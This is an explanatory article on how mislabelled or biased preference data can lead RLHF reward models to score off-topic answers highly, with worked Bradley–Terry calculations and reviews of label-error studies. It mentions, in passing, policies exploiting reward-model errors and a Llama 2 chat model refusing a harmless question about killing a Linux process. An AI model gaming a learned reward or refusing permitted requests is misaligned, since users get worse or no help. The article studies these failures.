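# How biased or mislabelled preference data can make reward models favour off-topic responses

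## Reward models, preference pairs and off-topic responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its output. It suits tasks, such as answering questions helpfully, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. The judgments are used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response to a prompt with a single number. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. If some of the judgments are wrong or biased, the reward model can learn to give high scores for features unrelated to the user's question, and training on those scores can make the language model's answers less relevant.

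*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models, using labellers' picks of the best of four responses to each input. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post and trained a summariser on their choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many kinds of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the three-step pattern that most explanations still follow.

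### From preference pairs to a score

The first step produces preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with the better response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose a user asks, "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" and a model drafts two replies, one explaining cold water and salt and the other recommending darker shirts. A labeller would probably mark the first as chosen. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do this labelling and, to speed it up, had them rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. A model can also do the labelling. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some reward models of their own on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged.

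A preference label only ranks a response against the other one in its pair. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and that both may be incorrect. So an off-topic response can be chosen without any labelling mistake if the other response was worse.

The second step fits the reward model to the pairs. The usual design takes a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Prompt and response go in together as one text. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses. To connect scores with labels, nearly everyone borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is the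 logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the salt-and-water reply scores 2.0 and the darker-shirts reply 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the model gives a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3.0 would give 95%.

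Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

For the pair above the loss is 0.31, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and training would push the scores in the wrong direction. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert notes, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. A reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, and it does not show that the response dealt with the question.

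In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 cross-validation, reward models predicted labellers' choices 72% of the time when they had trained on those labellers' data and 70% of the time when they had not. These figures give a sense of how rough the signal was in the system that made the method famous.

A second way to get automatic verdicts is to prompt an ordinary language model to pick the better of two responses. A model used this way is called an LLM judge or a generative reward model. Several of the best-known tests with off-topic answers were built for such judges, and a scalar reward model would not necessarily make the same mistakes.

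### Putting the reward model to work

The third step uses the scores. The language model in training is called the policy, since in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is a whole response. Its starting point, usually a model that has already learned from example answers, is the reference policy. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

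The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward over the prompts in the set $D$, minus a penalty for how far its distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This KL penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. Malik and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their main runs. With that value, if the policy is a hundred times more likely than the reference policy to give a response, the deduction for that response is $0.05 \times \log 100$, or about 0.23 points of reward.

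*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says the penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues used the KL term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL term was still the most popular restraint in 2026. Its effect on relevance is only indirect. It penalises departures from the reference policy, so it helps keep responses on topic only to the extent that the reference policy stayed on topic.

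Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores with less compute and without changing the policy's weights. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt when they compared 113 reward models this way. If one of 16 replies about the wine stain is off-topic and the reward model scores it highest, the user gets that reply.

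Leading developers have since moved well beyond three steps. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code where a program can check the answer, and the merging of several specialist models into one. Some of these recipes still use learned preference scores. For example, the last training stage of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed checkable problems with general preference reward models. No program can check the answers to open-ended questions like the one about the shirt.

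None of these stages contains a separate term for relevance, so a reward model can learn to favour relevant responses only if the labels reflect relevance and the fitting preserves that preference. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation as numerically decoupled. They note that developers assume a rising reward means a better model, although the mathematics does not guarantee it.

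### Four grades of off-topic response

An off-topic response is one that does not address what the prompt asks, however well written it is. Such responses fail in different ways, and a reward model that catches one kind may miss another. The table sorts them into four grades, using the wine stain prompt for every example. The grthe numbers are for reference and do not indicate how harmful a response is, since grades 1 and 4 are equally useless to someone trying to remove the stain.

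| Grade | What the response is | A reply to "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrelated | An answer to a prompt with no connection to this one | "Feed the sourdough starter with equal weights of flour and water each morning." |
| 2. Neighbouring | An answer to a similar but different question | "To keep red wine from staining your teeth, sip water between glasses." |
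| 3. Drifting | An answer that begins on topic, then drifts or carries irrelevant insertions | "Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water. Red wine has a long history in Bordeaux, where …", followed by three paragraphs on vineyards |
| 4. Generic | Empty text, or text that would fit any prompt | "Great question! There are several good approaches, and the right one depends on your situation." |

Research on evaluators has concentrated on grade 2, largely because there is a simple method for producing it. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, matched an instruction with the most similar other instruction in the same data set that still fell below a similarity threshold. They then paired a weaker model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger source's answer to the neighbouring one. The second answer tends to be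 more polished, but it responds to the wrong instruction. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had GPT-4 write the neighbouring instruction instead and used the resulting pairs as training data.

Malik and colleagues adapted the method for the Focus section of their benchmark. One of their prompts is a request for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three rejected answers cover the bombings' influence on post-war international relations, their environmental effects, and the shift in American public opinion. Because all three are about the bomb, a hurried labeller could easily accept one as on-topic.

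Grade 3 is harder to define because part of the response is fine. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) includes a test in which a language model lengthens a good response and adds slight topical drift while keeping it polite and fluent. Insertions can be much smaller. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists reward-model biases with examples of these: a country's population in brackets after its name, the atomic number of any chemical element mentioned, and a reminder to vote at the end of an answer about politics. The list illustrates these insertions but doesn't show how often they occur. Drift is a matter of degree, so researchers studying grade 3 have to state how much of it they count as off-topic.

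Grade 4 has the least coverage of the three. The closest Malik and colleagues come to it is allowing for "generally unresponsive" answers among the rejected ones in Focus, but their printed example contains only neighbouring answers.

### Wrong, verbose, out-of-distribution, off-policy

Being off-topic and being wrong are separate faults. A reply that recommends ironing the wine stain to lift it out is on topic but wrong, since heat tends to set stains. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers mark separately whether a response failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it made things up. Park and colleagues drew a similar line between 3,062 off-topic training examples and 5,442 "erroneous" ones. However, some of their erroneous examples are also off-topic by the grades above, because the errors they planted include adding irrelevant parts and deviating from the instruction, as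 well as wrong facts and omissions.

Verbosity is the fault most easily confused with drifting off topic. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored several answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" Plain "Rome" scored highest, and "It is Rome" scored slightly lower because of the filler. With "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score dropped when the extra phrase began and then partly recovered, while "Rome, also known as The City of Love" lost reward for its false ending. The longer answers are wordy or wrong, but they all stay on topic. To separate the two faults, *Causal Decomposition* includes one comparison that changes only the length of a response and another that sets an on-topic response against a longer one that drifts. The second comparison alone could not distinguish a preference for length from indifference to topic.

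The terms "out-of-distribution" and "off-policy" also sound similar to "off-topic", but neither describes what a response is about. A response is out-of-distribution for a reward model if it is unlike anything in that model's training data. Stain-removal advice in Welsh verse would probably be out-of-distribution but still on topic, while the off-topic sourdough reply might closely resemble that data. *Definitions & Background*, a glossary of the field, explains that preference data is on-policy, in the looser sense common in this work, when the model currently being trained generated it, and off-policy when another model did. Even a perfect answer is therefore off-policy if it came from another company's model. Both properties can affect how trustworthy a reward model's score is.

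### Refusals, clarifying questions and broader answers

A definition of "off-topic" should not include every refusal, because a refusal can be the right response. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, one prompt requests a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and mentions infection and scarring, while the three rejected responses comply. People may disagree with that preference on grounds of helpfulness or risk, but the refusal is still about tattoo guns. The evaluation guidance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also warns against marking down a safe refusal as evasive.

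Stock refusals are harder to grade. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would fit any prompt, which is the description of grade 4, so it is sensible to consider the request as well. Where there is a reason to decline, even a curt refusal is a response to the request, but the same sentence in reply to the wine-stain question is generic text. Some refusals belong in grade 2 instead, because they reply to a similar question that nobody asked. Lambert and Calandra recall that a Llama 2 chat model declined to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", as if the question were about killing a living creature.

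Clarifying questions are on topic when the answer depends on the missing information. For example, advice on removing a stain may depend on whether the stain is fresh or has been through the wash. Park and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a user asks for a summary of a text but forgets to include it. A good response asks for the text or admits the uncertainty. Weak models invent a summary, and Park and colleagues found that judge models tend to prefer the invented summary. That summary looks more on topic than the question does, so measuring relevance by surface resemblance can be misleading. Some questions, though, are irrelevant insertions. *Diff Mining* also lists a bias towards answers about sport that ask users for their favourite teams.

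A useful answer to a broader question should count as on topic if it also answers the actual question and that answer is easy to find. For example, if someone asks about red wine stains on cotton, a short guide to cotton stains that covers wine in the second paragraph should count. A guide that covered coffee, grease and ink but not wine would be a neighbouring answer, however good it was. The atomic-bomb answers fail by the same rule because they give plenty of information about the bomb but don't set out the reasons for and against its use.

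The user's context can also narrow the question. *Beyond Rubrics* gives the example of a request for ten topics for spinal anaesthesia research in nursing, where topics on patient education should rank above topics on drug dosage, which belong to anaesthesiology, even if the dosage list is more detailed. Judgments like this depend on guessing what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to infer the intent behind each prompt and to skip the prompt where the task was very unclear, and they acknowledged that a labeller's reading could differ from the user's intent. Careful people will classify some of these responses differently, and a measured rate of off-topic output will reflect that disagreement.

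### Irrelevant features and irrelevant content

Much of the research on faulty reward models concerns features of a response that are unrelated to its quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines several: the length in characters, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks as in "Sure!", the markers that produce bold type, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the query. Putting the salt-and-water advice in bold type adds an irrelevant feature, but the response is still good advice about a wine stain.

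A study showing that reward models give higher scores to responses with bold type is only indirect evidence that they favour off-topic responses. It shows that something other than relevance and quality affects the score. For an off-topic response to win, the bonus must also apply to off-topic responses and must exceed the penalty for irrelevance. Suppose a plain answer about wine stains scores 2.0, an off-topic answer about teeth scores 0.5, and bold type adds 0.3. The teeth answer in bold scores 0.8 and still loses. If the penalty for irrelevance were 0.2 instead of 1.5, it would score 2.1 and win. A study that varied only the bold type could not distinguish between these two cases.

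Some features are more closely tied to off-topic content than others. Once a response runs out of useful advice, any extra length may well be filled with off-topic material, such as a passage about vineyards. Word overlap with the query is a crude sign of relevance, so a reward model that gives credit for it will often be right, but it will also give credit to the reply about teeth, which shares "red wine" with the question. An inserted population figure or reminder to vote is content unrelated to what the user asked, so a reward model that scores a response higher for including it is directly favouring a grade 3 response.

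## Kinds of error in preference labels

A reward model learns from the labels how much to penalise irrelevance and reward other features, so the harm a wrong label does depends on which comparison is mislabelled. Random label noise means wrong labels that occur independently of what the prompt and responses contain, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. Systematic mislabelling means wrong labels concentrated on certain topics, features or annotators. Selection bias comes from which prompts, responses or annotators the data set includes, so it can occur even when every label is correct.

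### Random flips

Suppose a fraction $p$ of careful labellers would prefer response A to response B, and each label then has an independent chance $e$ of flipping. A ends up as "chosen" either because the labeller preferred A and the label survived, or because the labeller preferred B and the label flipped:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed preference is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks by about half, from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, but A still scores higher. Any pair keeps its order as long as $e$ is below one half, because $p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, which then has the same sign as $p - \tfrac12$.

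Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this model of noise to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that the flip rate $e$ is known and below one half. For a noise-corrected loss, they bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels would therefore take about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

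Random label flips shrink large reward gaps the most. If a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped, the observed preference rate cannot exceed $1-e$, so with 20% flipped no gap can exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39. An off-topic response that only one careful labeller in a thousand would choose should trail by 6.9 points, but the flips cut that to 1.38. A slight stylistic edge that wins 55% of the time falls only from 0.20 to 0.12. Random noise therefore weakens the penalty for irrelevance proportionally more than it weakens small bonuses for style, although in this example the penalty is still more than ten times larger.

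The calculation assumes that flips are independent of content, that the reward model can represent the right scores, and that there is enough data for its predictions to match the observed frequencies. It also considers each pair separately, but flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly across several pairs. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A should lead C by about 4.4. After 20% flips, the three gaps, fitted separately, would be 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two sum to 2.10 rather than 1.34, so the reward model's scores can only approximate the three gaps.

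Experiments mostly agree with the formula. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public data sets with randomly flipped labels. Accuracy fell little until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities had moved towards 0.5 without crossing it.

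How much a shrunken reward gap matters depends on how the reward model is used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but does not need accurate probabilities. That is true for best-of-n sampling. In policy training, the size of the gap also matters, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$.

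In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 training pairs labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic published in 2022. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average score gap halved at a swap rate of 16% in a small reward model and 33% in a larger one. At 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its reward had risen from 0.16 to 0.29. A plausible reason is that length is easy to detect, so a model can learn it even from labels too noisy for it to learn much else. Wu measured a preference for length and did not test for off-topic responses.

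### Errors that share a topic

Suppose that 2% of the pairs concern laundry, and that annotators misread a guideline and reversed 70% of the labels on those pairs. With $p = 0.9$ as before, the observed preference on laundry questions is $(1 - 1.4) \times 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.34$, so the better response now scores 0.66 points lower than the worse one. These errors affect only 1.4% of all labels, but they reverse the ranking on laundry questions, which 20% random noise did not do.

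The reversal barely changes overall accuracy, which falls from 90% to 88.4% when measured against careful labellers. However, developers usually measure accuracy against held-out labels with the same fault. On those labels, the reversed model scores 89.5% and a model that ranked laundry answers correctly would score 88.9%, so a developer who chose the higher-scoring model would choose the reversed one.

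The example relies on the same assumptions as before, except that the flips are independent only within the topic. It also assumes the reward model is flexible enough to treat laundry separately. A model that applied one rule to every topic would follow the other 98% of the data, and the reversal might not appear.

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random noise but doesn't correct systematic bias. More laundry pairs from the same annotators would only make the figure of 0.34 more precise. Majority voting can increase the error rate. If three labellers err independently, a majority vote cuts a 20% error rate to about 10% but raises a 70% error rate to 78%.

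A much milder systematic error can still affect a reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labellers whose condition, such as fatigue, slightly shifts their choices in one direction on one class of prompts. If the probability of choosing the favoured response rises from 0.50 to 0.53, its reward rises by 0.12 points. The paper argues that reward models will learn such a shift because it recurs across many pairs, whereas random errors go in both directions. This argument is based on how reward models are fitted, and 0.12 points would change which response scores higher only when the scores are already close.

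Software bugs can also cause systematic errors. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set with ratings from GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the data set's release.

In real data, whether a label is flipped probably depends on the pair of responses as well as the topic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as a function of the content and of how the two responses relate. Wu tested one version of this by swapping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest score gaps or on those with the narrowest. The small reward model ranked 23% of test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on clean labels when the widest-gap pairs were swapped, and 40% when the narrowest-gap pairs were.

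Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) support the same conclusion. The method detected wrong labels more reliably when the error was more obvious, but no method could undo flips on close calls. An unrelated answer marked as chosen should therefore be easier to find than a neighbouring answer that nearly fits the question. Concentrated errors can distort a ranking, as in the laundry example, but they don't always do so. When the simulations concentrated flips on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features followed a bell curve, the learned preference still pointed in the right direction.

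### Correct labels from a skewed sample

Preference data can be biased even when every label is right. If one strong model wrote most of the good answers in a data set and always opens with a short heading, the heading will predict which response won. The choice of annotators can skew the data in a similar way. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed widely on individual comparisons, although little of this disagreement showed in rankings of a handful of models. A company's data set would therefore depend on which group it hired, even if nobody made a mistake.

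Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for traces of such choices. They used PRISM, a set of conversations in which users compared responses from 21 language models, and Community Alignment, in which the responses to each prompt all came from the same model. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each data set, with each pair of responses included in 20 of them. A pair's memorisation score is the amount by which training on it raises the average probability that the reward model ranks it correctly. If that probability is 0.9 with the pair in the training data and 0.4 without it, the score is 0.5.

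Apart from how strongly the user preferred the chosen response, the best predictors of memorisation were details of how the dataset was built. In PRISM, the strongest of these was which AI system wrote each response. The reward models had no access to this information, but they could detect each system's style. They consistently scored some systems' responses higher, much as the users did, and had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a weaker system's response.

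In Community Alignment, users whose schooling ended at secondary level or earlier stood out because the reward models did markedly worse on pairs from them that were not in the training data. Almost all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the subjects they discussed. Since schooling and recruitment wave nearly coincide, the study cannot show which of the two the models had picked up.

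The reward models also overgeneralised simple rules. On unseen pairs, they favoured the longer response and the one that complied with the request, and they had to memorise the exceptions, including chosen responses of a single word. These findings are correlational, since no experiment changed one factor at a time, and the scores are noisy because each pair was held out only five times.

The study also did not test off-topic responses, but the finding about authorship is still relevant to them. A reward model that scores responses higher for having a strong system's style would do the same for that system's answer to a different question, as in the neighbouring answers that Zeng and colleagues built.

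### How unreliable real labels are

Most estimates of label error concern HH-RLHF. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, scored its pairs with eight highly ranked reward models and counted how many agreed with each label. All eight agreed with the label for only 37% of the pairs, one to three agreed for 18.7%, and none agreed for 7.1%.

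They then drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and had three annotators label them again, this time with "both are good" and "both are bad" as options. From the new labels and the annotators' notes they identified six sources of unreliability:

- plain mislabelling
- highly subjective questions
- different criteria for a good response
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- harmful suggestions in both responses
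- misinformation or irrelevant content in both responses

Of the pairs where the whole committee and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to plain mislabelling. In one such pair, a user agreed that board games were a great idea for a date and asked what else to try. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one proposed dancing, hiking and cooking together. Plain mislabelling explained only 2% of the pairs where the new annotators disagreed among themselves. Nearly all the rest involved subjective questions or differences over criteria or thresholds. These percentages are rough because there were so few pairs at each level.

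Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged this gap across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on these labels. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

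In one of the pairs they classed as incorrect, the preferred response was off-topic. The prompt was "How do you study for a test efficiently?", and the label favoured "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice. The chosen reply is generic text (grade 4). On average, the ten models scored it 5.86 points below the study advice.

An ensemble that learns from the labels it is checking can find errors only where most of the labels are right. In the laundry example, all ten models would learn the reversed ranking. The pairs with a negative gap would then be the 34% whose labels favour the better response, and a developer who "corrected" them would make all the labels wrong. An outside committee avoids this problem but has its own biases. If all eight members favour long answers, a correct label for a short one looks unreliable. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may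 differ from true human preferences.

Other studies give a range of figures for the same data set. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that a publicly available reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF disagreed with 26% of its labels. A GPT-4 labeller agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that an earlier version of the model had also ranked against the label. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 25% by a similar method. Its researchers flipped those labels, and training results suggested that this corrected more errors than it introduced.

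Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags probable label errors, and it flagged 39%. Their count of samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have given each response its own label. A preference label compares two responses, so labelling each one separately may explain some of the excess. The same program flagged 48% of SHP, a set of human preferences, but only 6% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set.

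| Source | What disagreed with the label | Share of HH-RLHF pairs | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | At least five of eight outside reward models | 25.8% | Tastes that the committee shares |
| Wang and colleagues | The average of ten reward models trained on the data | About 25% | Correct labels in a mostly mislabelled region |
| Revel and colleagues | One reward model trained partly on the data | 26% | Ambiguous pairs, or a weak model |
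| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab | 39% (of single responses) | Labels that make sense only in pairs |
| Wu | 50 new participants | 43.9% (of judgments on a sample) | Honest differences, or careless participants |

The first three rows all use reward models as the judge, and those models may make similar mistakes, so the agreement among these rows is weaker evidence than it seems.

None of these methods can separate error from honest disagreement when each pair has a single label. An observed preference of 0.74 could come from a 90–10 split with 20% of labels flipped, or from a 74–26 split with none flipped. Agreement rates between labellers have the same limitation. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which could mean that all pairs had a right answer and each labeller erred on about 16% of them, or that nobody erred and opinion on a typical pair split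 84 to 16.

Collecting several labels per pair helps separate noise from real disagreement, especially when the same person labels a pair more than once. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators disagreed by more than a slight preference on 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, where each example has three to five annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it obscures a true label, and signal when it reflects the annotators' own beliefs and experience. A labeller who reverses a choice when shown the same pair again is probably adding noise, while two labellers who disagree and each repeat their choice have a real difference of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats low consistency on retesting as a sign that the person had no preference to report.

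### Features that the labels favour

Biased labels also make some features more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a large collection that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If the responses differed in no other way, these rates would correspond to reward bonuses of 0.64 and 0.18 points under the Bradley–Terry model.

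Answers usually differ in more than one feature, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible, and showed the pairs to people and to four reward models trained on Skywork. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

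Lists were the exception. People liked them too, and the reward models matched the human majority on about 85% of those pairs, so the 65.5% is poor evidence of bad labels and may just reflect a common preference. The evidence for bias is stronger for jargon, where a slight skew toward it in the labels accompanied a strong skew in the models. Even there, the study shows a correlation and doesn't prove that the labels caused the models' skew.

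Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a preference for irrelevant features but did not measure off-topic output. Their vague answers are the closest to being off-topic. One such answer, to a question about the health benefits of exercise, says that exercise helps with weight and supports health. This is on topic, but it would be generic text if it were a little vaguer.

### Why a labeller might choose an answer that misses the question

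A labeller can judge fluency and confidence from the response alone, but judging relevance requires comparing the response with the prompt. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, suggest that labellers try to make the task easier, and so rely more on surface qualities than on those that take effort to check.

One experiment used hidden instructions to make language models sound more or less assertive, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with the researchers' own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also missed more cases where an assertive response misrepresented information from the request, an error close to answering a different question. But assertiveness made no significant difference when the crowdworkers judged directly whether a response went off topic.

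The same study contains stronger evidence that polished writing doesn't stop people from noticing when a response is off-topic. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included pairs in which one response was the same model's answer to a different input. Annotators rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time. The responses were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, so a mismatch would usually have been obvious. The result is therefore little evidence of how well people spot answers on a closely related topic, such as those about the atomic bomb in RewardBench 2.

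Wu shows that people can easily justify an answer that misses the question. Fifty participants chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the screen showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the swaps. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant picked the response that gave a reason. When shown the other response, which described a bright planet and gave no reason, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The original choice was sound, so the label was not wrong, but the example suggests that asking labellers to write a justification is a weak safeguard.

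When both responses are irrelevant, a labeller forced to choose without a "both are bad" option has to decide on some other basis, and polish is an easy one. The label isn't wrong, but it teaches the reward model that polish raises the score of an off-topic response. Among the pairs that Yeh and colleagues' annotators marked as "both are bad", 36% contained misinformation or irrelevant content in both responses. Because this category combines misinformation with irrelevant content, the share of pairs with two off-topic responses is unknown.

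## How a reward model can score a response without regard to its prompt

Even accurate labels can leave a reward model with little information about relevance, because in most preference pairs both responses are on topic. The argument has five steps:

1. In ordinary preference data, both responses address the prompt.
2. Relevance therefore barely differs within a pair.
3. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything the two responses have in common cancels out.
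4. The data therefore provide little information about how many points an irrelevant response should lose.
5. Length, formatting and other shortcuts do differ within pairs, and wherever they help to predict the label, training gives them weight in the score.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) states the first premise by calling the two responses "always contextual and on-topic", usually because a language model wrote both in reply to the prompt. This is a reasonable description of most pairs, but the "That's a tough one" pair in HH-RLHF is an exception. The third premise is exact because it follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. The fourth is the most open to dispute.

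Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a reward model's training loss can fall even if its scores depend on the responses alone. There are far more possible responses than training examples, so the data rarely include the same pair of responses with a second prompt that reverses the label. Liu and colleagues point out that if the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. In the 700,000 pairs they used for training, the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time.

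### A toy model with two features

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features:

$$r(x,y) = a\,R(x,y) + b\,P(y)$$

Here $R$ is relevance, which runs from 0 for an off-topic response to 1 for one that fully addresses the prompt, and $P$ is polish, which depends on the response alone. Within a pair, the two scores therefore differ by:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = a\,\big[R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big] + b\,\big[P(y_c) - P(y_r)\big]$$

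When both responses have a relevance of 1, the first bracket is zero and $a$ drops out of the loss. The labels still determine $b$, which settles at about 1 if labellers choose the response with one more point of polish 73% of the time. But the labels would be equally probable whether $a$ were 0.5, 2 or 10.

The value of $a$ matters as soon as an off-topic response turns up. Suppose the salt-and-water reply about the shirt has a polish of 1, and a much better written reply about wine and teeth has a polish of 3. For the question about the shirt, the first reply scores $a + 1$ and the second scores 3. If $a$ is 10, the reply about the shirt wins by 8 points. If $a$ is 0.5, the reply about teeth wins by 1.5. In general, the off-topic response wins whenever

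$$b\,(P_{\text{off}} - P_{\text{on}}) > a\,(R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{off}})$$

The training data also can't show whether polish should count at all when a response is off-topic. Most people would probably say that good writing is worth little in an answer to the wrong question, which suggests multiplying the features to get $r = b\,R\,P$. With both relevances equal to 1 in every pair, this formula gives the same score differences as the weighted sum, and so the same loss. But it gives the reply about teeth a score of 0, however well written that reply is.

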